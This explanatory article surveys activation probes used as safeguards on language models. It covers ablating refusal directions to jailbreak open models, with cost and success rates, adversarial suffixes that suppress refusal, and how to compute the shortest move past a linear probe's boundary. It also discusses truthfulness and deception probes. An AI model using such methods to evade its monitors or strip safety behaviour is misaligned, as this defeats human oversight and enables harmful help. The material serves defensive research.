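# Activation probes and the adversarial robustness of language models

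## Probes, directions and the attackers they face

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. The probe turns these numbers into a score for some property of the request, such as whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. If the score is high, the operator can block the reply or send the request to a slower, more careful check. Adversarial robustness is how well such a defence works against people who choose their inputs to defeat it.

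Probes began as a research tool for finding out what a network represents, and companies now use them as safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect cyber-offensive prompts. This work informed the probes that the company runs on public versions of its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe screens every exchange. Probes are attractive because they add little computation, since the model already computes the activations they read. The Anthropic team estimates that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

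### From text to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 48 in Gemma-3-12B). Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer, written h, is therefore its starting vector plus the outputs of all blocks up to and including that layer.

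Attention carries information forward, so the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. But a request of 500 tokens yields 500 activations at every layer, and as part of training the probe, the designer must decide which of them to use and how to combine them.

The simplest probe is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the standard recipe, which is to collect labeled examples, save the model's activations for them at one layer, and fit a logistic regression to find the w and b that best separate the two classes. The operator then picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above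 it. The activations that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions and its flat equivalent in thousands of dimensions.

### Reading a direction and writing to it

The weights w define a direction in activation space. The score rises as h moves along that direction and stays the same as h moves at right angles to it. Much of the literature concerns two such directions. Activations differ along a refusal direction between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. They differ along a truthfulness direction between true and false statements, or between honest and dishonest answers. The simplest way to find either direction is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other, which gives the mean difference.

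In probing, the operator computes a score from the activation h without changing the model's computation. Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation while the model runs, h′ = h + a·v, which changes everything that later layers compute. Directional ablation also changes the activation, by removing the component of h along one direction. For a vector r of length 1, the new activation is h′ = h − (r·h) r.

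The vector that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose activations have just two numbers, and harmful and harmless requests differ on average only in the first, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Suppose also that the two numbers share some noise, so that within each class they vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear probe is then proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second number cancels noise in the first. Steering along (1, −0.8) would put much of the change into the second number, which has nothing to do with harm. In general, the best separating direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance of activations within each class.

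Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this split in three real models. They built a series of directions running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the plain mean difference, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). They computed their directions from a formula instead of training them, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that the same holds for trained probes.

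A direction that predicts a concept well can still have little effect on the rest of the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains this by breaking the effect of a small push along a direction into a product of three factors. Capacity is how much the later layers react to the push. Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept, since a push can hardly promote words that already have almost no probability. Alignment is whether the reaction goes towards the concept or towards something unrelated. Because the factors multiply, one low value is enough to make the effect small, and poor alignment can even reverse it. Across four models, the later layers reacted mainly to a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions available, and these directions varied with the context. Mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than linear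 probes. When Shafran and Geva trained probes only within the high-capacity region, median steering improved by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection fell by 3%.

Weak probes are the most likely to mislead. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies directions that predict when a model will give in and flip its answer. It reports that ablating a direction with a validation score of 0.632 changed nothing, although the score was well above chance. Ablating a direction at 0.710 also had no effect, while ablating one at 0.778 cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a cut-off score.

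Good detection is not evidence that the probe has found what makes the model help with a harmful request. An attacker who learns w knows how to lower the probe's score, but this may not help them change what the model does.

### Attacks and how to count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model help with a request its safety training should make it refuse. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most target questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker has to find one only once. In both cases the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim of someone else, who hides an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads and wrongly obeys. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes this weakness to language models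 receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

A static attack takes no account of the defence being tested and is usually a jailbreak from a published collection. An adaptive attack targets that defence, by design or by repeated optimisation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only adaptive attacks can show a defence to be robust. Their own attacks got past 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Researchers who build on probes accept this argument. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports encouraging results against standard jailbreaks but adds that these cannot establish security, because the attacks were not adapted to the defence.

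Evaluations of probes use a few measures. The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 20 and 3, and two harmless ones score 5 and −5. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

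A safeguard can have a high AUROC and still be useless. A public service can flag only a tiny share of harmless requests, perhaps one in a thousand, but false positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's width. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore measured the area under the curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

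The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour despite the defence. Attackers can try more than once, so their chance of succeeding at least once can be much higher than this rate. If each attempt succeeds 3% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice the probability may be lower, because attempts resemble one another and a provider may close the account long before the hundredth.

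### What each attacker can see and change

NIST classifies attackers by what they know and what they control. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little beyond its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. An attacker trying to evade a probe may know everything about the model but not control the server that runs it.

Most people reach a commercial model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a hosted system. They choose the words of the conversation and sometimes a few settings, such as how random the replies should be. The provider keeps the weights, the activations and the probe. An attacker who writes a prompt injection usually controls only one document and often cannot see the reply.

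Some users can also tell whether the defence fired, because the reply breaks off in the middle or a standard notice replaces it. These users can change nothing more than before, but they now learn something about where the boundary lies from each attempt. Attacks that use such yes-or-no feedback have long been used against other classifiers, and NIST says they typically need under a thousand queries. Much of the evidence comes from images, where an attacker can make changes of any size, so attacks on text may need more. If the interface returned the probe's numerical score, the attacker would learn far more from each query. An operator who blocks replies openly reveals the yes-or-no result. Flagging replies silently for later review reveals less, but the user still receives the reply.

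A person who downloads an open-weights model can inspect every activation, steer the model, ablate parts of it and retrain it. They can also leave out the original developer's probe, because the probe is separate from the model. The model produces h, and then software on the operator's server computes w·h + b and acts on the result. Protection that survives a download has to be in the weights themselves, and even then the owner can try to train it away.

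Open weights also help attackers when the probe does run. Many companies host open models behind their own safeguards. An attacker can study a local copy of such a model and send only the finished text to the guarded one. This attacker has white-box knowledge of the model but only black-box access to the deployment.

An attacker who also holds the probe's weights can score any text privately, without querying the guarded service, so failed attempts don't alert the operator. An insider could have the weights, or they could leak. Security researchers often assume that the attacker has them, on the principle that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design, and Nasr and colleagues take the same view. Secrecy may also protect the probe less than it seems to. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between models from different families, using a linear map fitted on neutral text, and the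 transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A probe trained on a different model might therefore resemble the hidden one, but the experiment did not test whether the resemblance is close enough to plan an attack with.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the attacker chooses, changes the function that turns text into activations. The same request now produces a different h, while w and b stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning need not hurt a probe much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and tested them on later versions of the same models. The probes separated the classes about as well as before, even though the further training had rotated the underlying direction by up to 35 degrees. But nobody had trained those versions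 to defeat the probe. Some providers sell fine-tuning through an API, so a customer may be able to fine-tune a model without having its weights. The provider can then still inspect the training data, run the probe and retrain it on the altered model, but it can do none of this when the fine-tuned model is on a private machine.

### How far an activation has to move

For an attacker who knows w and b and can move h freely, the strength of a linear probe comes down to one length. Take the threshold to be zero, so that the boundary is the set of points where w·h + b = 0. A move by a vector δ changes the score by w·δ. For a move of given length, the change is largest when δ points along w or directly against it, and it then equals the length of w times the length of δ. The shortest move that reaches the boundary therefore has length

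distance = |w·h + b| / ||w||

where ||w|| is the length of w. For a threshold t other than zero, b − t takes the place of b.

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance from h to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The shortest move to the boundary is in the direction opposite to w. It subtracts (2.4, 3.2) from h, giving (0.6, 0.8). The score there is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0, so the new point is on the boundary, and any further step in the same direction takes it to the unflagged side.

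Other routes to the boundary are longer. If only the first number could change, it would have to fall by 20/3, or about 6.7. A move at right angles to w, such as (4, −3), leaves the score at 20 however far it goes. Directional ablation along w deletes the whole component that the probe measures, so every input ends up with the score b, here −5, which is past the boundary.

The score alone does not measure the safety margin, because doubling both w and b doubles the score to 40 but leaves the boundary and the distance unchanged. The significance of a distance of 4 also depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker found that the variance of activations within a class averaged about 0.01 per dimension in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A move of length 4 is therefore forty times the typical standard deviation of one coordinate in the first model and less than a tenth of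 it in the second. Distances in different models can be compared only after dividing them by a measure of spread such as this one.

### What the distance leaves out

The calculation assumes that the attacker can set h to any value. Someone who runs the model can do that, but an API user can only choose the text, and the model's layers determine the resulting activations. There may be no text whose activation is (0.6, 0.8). The same problem appears in older work on malware detection, where an attacker may know which features would fool the classifier but be unable to write a working program that has them.

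Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved this intuition formally in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is very large but finite, and the activations they produce are scattered points in a continuous space. The proof shows that adding a steering vector almost surely moves the activation to a point that no prompt can reach. Even if the vector is chosen to make the steered state match some prompt at one token, the match fails at the next. Searches in three open models also found no prompt that reproduced the steered states. Mishra and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model from inside does not show that a user could get the same behaviour through text.

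That is right, but an attacker does not need the exact match that the theorem rules out. A linear probe passes any text whose activation falls on the far side of its boundary, and that region is unlimited. Text can also partly imitate steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports near-perfect imitation for one concept, answering in German, and weaker imitation for refusal, in tests on a few dozen prompts each. The distance is thus a true lower bound on how far the activation must move, but a poor measure of how hard the attack is, because changing one word may move h a long way and a complete paraphrase may hardly move it.

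The other omission favours the defender. The attacker has to get below the threshold and still receive harmful help that is worth having. Harmless requests also score below the threshold, so evaluations need to score both conditions together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it met at least half as many criteria on a detailed marking scheme as an unprotected model's reply. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, the defence won if it raised a flag at any point while the model was writing.

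How hard it is for an attacker to meet both conditions depends on what the probe has learned. If w tracks something the model needs in order to understand the request, a disguise that lowers the score will also tend to spoil the answer. But if w tracks only a correlate, such as a tone of voice common in the training examples, the attacker can drop the tone and still get the same answer. The difference between predicting a behaviour and causing it therefore matters in practice, and detection scores on ordinary test data cannot be used to tell which case holds.

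Some evidence suggests that disguising a request and its reply to get past a classifier makes the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks that had worked against an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers, which judged text and did not use activations. Both attacks broke up the request and disguised the reply. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% under the first attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and to 49% under the second. The loss varied a good deal between the two attacks, though, and the Anthropic team expects attackers to find disguises that reduce performance less.

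## What a known refusal direction gives an attacker

Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests. In 2024, researchers published a simple way to find a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it declines. An attacker who has the weights can remove that direction while the model runs. One who can only send text has to find words with the same effect, which is harder and has worked less well in experiments.

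### How researchers found the direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before the reply, once it had processed the request and the few fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it to mark where the reply begins.

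The refusal direction r is the average of the harmful set minus the average of the harmless set. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂.

The models refused nearly all harmful instructions and answered nearly all harmless ones, so the two sets differed both in harmfulness and in the model's response. Subtracting the sets' average activations can't separate these two differences. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect on behaviour, but noted that it might represent harm or danger instead.

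### With the weights: removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation, h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂, removes the component of the activation h along the refusal direction r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), then r̂·h = 3 + 4 = 7. The new activation is (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and its product with r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A later layer could write the component back, so Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and every token. Anyone with the weights can also permanently edit them so that no layer writes along r̂, which has exactly the same effect.

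Ablating r nearly eliminated refusal on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Arditi and colleagues also added r to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused many of them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These two experiments show that r affects refusal, whereas many directions predict a behaviour without affecting it.

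The researchers also tested how often the edited models gave harmful help, using 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and a classifier to judge the replies. The attack succeeded on 79.2% of requests for Qwen 7B, 84.3% for Qwen 14B and 78.0% for Qwen 72B, while the unedited models complied with between 7% and 9.5%. The rates for the three Llama-2 models were 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% with their default system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation that contains safety guidelines. Without it, the rates rose to 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9%. Anyone who runs the model privately can leave out the system prompt, so the higher rates better indicate what this attacker can do.

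The attack is also cheap. Arditi and colleagues estimated that it costs less than five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Computing r requires only the instructions, without the examples of harmful answers needed for the earlier method of removing safety training by fine-tuning.

The edited models lost little of their ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9% before the edit, and 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, down from 91.2%. Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently, with Llama-3 70B dropping from 61.8% to 59.5%. Some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, and a model that never declines may well answer these differently. Disguising a request to get past a classifier can reduce a model's ability far more than this edit did, as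 Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 showed.

### One direction or several

Later work has confirmed that the direction matters, but not that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used training instead of averaging to find directions that control refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. Ablating these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than ablating the mean difference.

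Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here is the set of all sums λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … in which the directions b₁, b₂ and so on are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled controlled refusal. The more dimensions a cone had, the more of its directions worked poorly, although larger Qwen 2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

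A five-dimensional cone may involve fewer than five separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, because the layers mix their inputs. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other equally present in the activations at every layer. Several directions passed, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the mean difference alone.

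This independence could help a defender. If an attack suppresses refusal through one direction but leaves an independent one unchanged, a probe that reads the second direction should still flag the attack. The study did not test a probe this way.

An attacker who has the weights can do much better by removing several refusal directions instead of one. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) argued that the useful directions need not be at right angles to each other. They computed several closely related directions, each for a different part of the range of harmful requests, and removed between two and seven at once. On HarmBench, the attack success rate for Llama-3 8B was 88%, compared with 15% when they removed only the mean-difference direction. For Gemma 2 9B it was 96% instead of 39%, and for a model with extra training against such attacks it rose from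 5% to 26%. The older Qwen 7B gained much less, going from 81% to 88%. Some of the gain may come from searching for the best combination of directions for each model.

Their results also show how much these rates depend on the set-up. They could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama-2 7B with its system prompt, and got 0% instead, possibly in part because they computed the direction from different and much larger sets of instructions.

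The single direction fails most clearly on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench requests before any edit, after removing the mean difference, and after removing five directions that Winninger found by a different method.

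| Model | Unedited | Mean difference removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Part of the effect in the smallest model may be general damage, since removing random directions from it also raised the success rate, from 22% to 45%. In the 8B and 14B models, removing up to ten random directions changed nothing.

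Size alone is unlikely to explain why the single direction fails in the larger models. Removing one direction achieved a 78% success rate in the older Qwen 72B, and Winninger got 65% from Qwen2.5 7B, which does not reason before answering. The cause may be reasoning before answering or newer safety training, but the experiments did not separate the two.

The low rates for the 14B model are weak evidence of safety. Its MMLU score also fell after the edit, for reasons Winninger could not explain, so the method may have missed the relevant directions and damaged others. Anyone who has the weights can also still fine-tune the model. The measurements are rough, too. Winninger notes that changing the judging model's instructions can change the score, and that even human graders would struggle to grade a reply that explains how to make a bomb with soap as the main ingredient. This uncertainty makes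 small differences in the table hard to interpret, but it can hardly explain the gap between 80% and 7%.

### With text alone: reaching the direction

Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction even though their creators didn't know about it. One example is the adversarial suffix, a string, usually meaningless to humans, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Researchers were finding these suffixes by automated search before anyone had published the refusal direction.

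Arditi and colleagues examined what one of these suffixes did inside Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The unchanged instructions produced activations strongly aligned with the refusal direction, and the random string made little difference. The adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions.

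Adding a suffix to a harmful instruction left much less of the component that leads to refusal just before the reply. Researchers traced this drop to attention heads, the units within an attention block that each bring in information from certain earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but they drew mostly on the suffix when it was present. This explanation is based on a single suffix in one small model.

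Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They produced 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and tested whether a suffix made for one request also worked on others. Suffixes that pushed activations further back along the refusal direction were more likely to work, and requests that were only weakly aligned with that direction to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Ball and colleagues also used these findings to improve existing attacks, so knowing the direction can be of some use to an attacker who works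 through text.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would both suppress one of their independent directions and jailbreak the model. The suffixes greatly reduced the direction's presence in the activations and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction itself. This shows that text can suppress the direction. But because the search also optimized for an ordinary jailbreak, suppressing the direction may not account for the full 36%.

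*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tested the idea more directly by searching for text that reproduces the activations of a model steered away from refusal. Without any attack, the four models tested gave harmful help on 4.5% to 13.6% of 22 harmful requests. With the optimised text, the rate was 27.3% for Gemma-2-2B and 40.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. Steering Gemma-2-2B with the vector itself gave 50%, so the text recovered only part of the vector's effect.

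In these tests, both models' replies avoided standard refusal phrases on 90.9% of requests, but a classifier judged the replies harmful only about a third to a half as often. Moving the activations away from refusal therefore often stopped the models from declining without making them produce the harmful content. Studies that count every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack will overstate what an attacker gains.

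The thesis also compared this method with a standard suffix search that did not use the direction. The activation-based search succeeded on 6 of the 22 requests for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3 for the standard search. For Qwen3-1.7B, the standard search had 11 successes and the activation-based search had 9. With so few requests, neither difference means much, and the results provide no evidence that targeting the direction is consistently better than an ordinary search.

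In all these experiments the attacker sends only text, but to find that text they need a copy of the model whose activations they can read. If a company hosts an open model, the attacker can prepare the text on a private copy. They can't do this with a closed model, unless text or directions found on another model also work on it.

### From open models to closed ones

Evidence on whether suffixes transfer between models is mixed, even among open models. The thesis also reports a search for single suffixes that would work on many requests, and tests of those suffixes on related models. One suffix succeeded on 45.5% of its training requests in Gemma-2-2B, but on none of them in Gemma-2-9B and 9.1% in an older Gemma model of similar size. The success rate of a suffix from Llama-3.2-3B fell from 36.4% to 4.5% in the 1B version. Suffixes from Qwen3-1.7B kept more of their effect. The success rate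 of one fell from 45.5% to 31.8% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 9.1% in Qwen3-4B. Another, trained on a different selection of requests, succeeded on 35% of them in Qwen3-1.7B, 40% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 25% in Qwen3-4B. Ball and colleagues found that transfer can also be asymmetric, with suffixes made for Llama-3.2-1B working on Qwen-2.5-3B more often than the reverse.

Directions may carry over better than suffixes. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between model families, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. But the researchers needed activations from both models to fit the map between them, and an outsider can't get these from a closed model. Even an attacker who correctly guessed the closed model's direction would still have to find text that moves activations along it, without being able to see whether a given text does.

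Researchers disagree about how well jailbreaks transfer between models. Ball and colleagues treat transfer as well established by earlier work, whereas Arditi and colleagues call it unclear whether jailbreaks optimised on open models work on closed ones, whose internals an attacker can't access. Neither team tested a closed model, nor did the thesis. How much an open model's refusal direction helps an attacker against a closed model is therefore not established.

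### Harmfulness or refusal: what a probe should read

An attack that suppresses refusal also lowers the score of a probe that reads the refusal direction, even if the attacker doesn't know the probe exists. The same is true of any detector that measures how closely a request's activations resemble those of refused requests. A probe that reads whether a request is harmful would be harder to fool this way, provided that the model represents harmfulness separately from its tendency to refuse.

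Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whether to refuse it. They examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations of harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model answered, but at the end of the chat format's fixed tokens, just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. Removing these fixed tokens lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%, which fits the idea that refusal forms at those tokens.

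Zhao and colleagues computed a mean difference at each position and tested the two resulting directions. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they could not distinguish the directions by refusals alone. Instead, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The refusal direction thus seems to make the model decline without changing its assessment of the request.

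The distinction between harmfulness and refusal also appears in jailbreaks. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Jailbreaks that rephrase a request persuasively could lower both.

Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which compares the activations at the end of an instruction with the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded against each model. It caught between 91% and 100% of the adversarial suffixes. It caught all the templates used against the two Llama models but only 53.5% of those used against Qwen2. It was weaker overall on persuasion, with detection rates of 41.6% for Llama-2, 65% for Llama-3 and 75% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, caught only 0%, 6.8% and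 17.8% of the persuasion attacks, respectively, but it caught far more of the templates used against Qwen2 than Latent Guard did.

These results support reading harmfulness, with some reservations. Latent Guard was right between 78.5% and 100% of the time on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. These requests are unusually hard to classify, but an error rate near 20% would be far too high for a public service. The jailbreaks were static and targeted the model, not the guard. The persuasion results show that text can lower the harmfulness score while the model still complies. They do not show how useful the replies were, because Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, the method that overstated success in the ETH thesis.

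Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of these requests hardly changed. The internal representation of refusal was similarly stable, so this result is no reason to prefer either representation for a probe. It does suggest that a provider's probe could keep working after a customer's fine-tuning has stopped the model from refusing, at least if the customer was not trying to defeat the probe.

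Whether a probe targets harmfulness or refusal affects where it should read activations and what its training labels mean. The activation at the end of the user's instruction is a better place to look for harmfulness than the one just before the reply. The training data should also include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Without these cases, a probe could score perfectly in training by predicting refusal, then fail on jailbreaks that suppress refusal.

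## What a known truthfulness direction gives an attacker

A truthfulness direction separates true statements from false ones. An attacker who runs the model could use it to steer the model towards false answers, and one who only supplies text could use it to look for wording that a truth or deception probe misreads. How well either attack works depends on what the direction tracks, which differs between probes.

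### How researchers found truthfulness directions

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a set of 6,084 factual statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took true statements from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by substituting a value from another row. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each statement and trained a small neural network to tell true from false, testing it each time on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after they used some of those sentences to adjust the threshold.

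A neural network with several layers does not yield a single direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truthfulness direction in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To locate where the models store the truth of a statement, they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, one token and layer at a time, and checked whether the model became more likely to label the false statement true. Activations at the end of the sentence, including those at the full stop, had a strong effect. Marks and Tegmark then took the mean difference between the activations for true and false statements at that point as the truthfulness direction.

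In the two larger models, this direction carried over between unrelated subjects. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, and these probes correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The direction also does more than track how probable a text is. LLaMA-2 70B rates "France" as the most likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on sentences like this.

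*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why truthfulness directions arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, a model can predict later words better by tracking whether the text it is reading is mostly true. A one-layer model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later learned to linearly separate true statements from false ones.

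Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used truthfulness directions to change what a model writes. They worked with the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, and trained a probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B. The best head predicted whether an answer was truthful with 83.3% accuracy. While the model wrote, they changed the output x of each of the 48 best heads to

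x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is the truthfulness direction in that head, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and α sets the strength, here 15.

Li and colleagues multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by declining to comment. Steering raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% for LLaMA-7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, a random direction raised the score by less than one point. The same truthfulness directions brought smaller gains on other tests, such as a rise from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt was more effective than steering for LLaMA-7B, raising its score to 49.5%.

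### Truth, belief and deception

A model can make a false statement without meaning to deceive, because deception depends on how the statement relates to what the model has learned to believe, not on whether the statement is true. For example, a model that learned a myth from its training data may repeat it in good faith. If the same model tries to lie about the myth, it may state the truth by accident.

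Philosophers and researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model as having a belief if the model answers several related questions consistently. An evaluator can then count a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, even if the belief is wrong.

Most truthfulness probes learned from labels of the first kind. Azaria and Mitchell describe their classifier as detecting what the model "believes", but they labelled each statement by whether it was true. These labels match the model's beliefs only for facts the model knows. Marks and Tegmark explicitly limit their claim to factual truth, excluding cases where a model deceives or follows an instruction to answer wrongly. Because their statements were simple and uncontroversial, they also could not separate truth from what people commonly believe. Li and colleagues used truthful and false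 answers about misconceptions. Tillman and Mossing trained probes to predict whether ChatGPT-4o's own answers to difficult factual questions were correct, so their "incorrect" class includes honest mistakes.

Deception probes are trained on a different contrast, between a model's honest and deceptive states. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained such probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, and also tried asking the model a follow-up question and reading its activations there. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 from their work on Llama-3.3-70B. As Kumar points out, benchmarks for such probes, including his own, create the contrast by instructing the model to be honest or deceptive, so the label records what the model was told to do.

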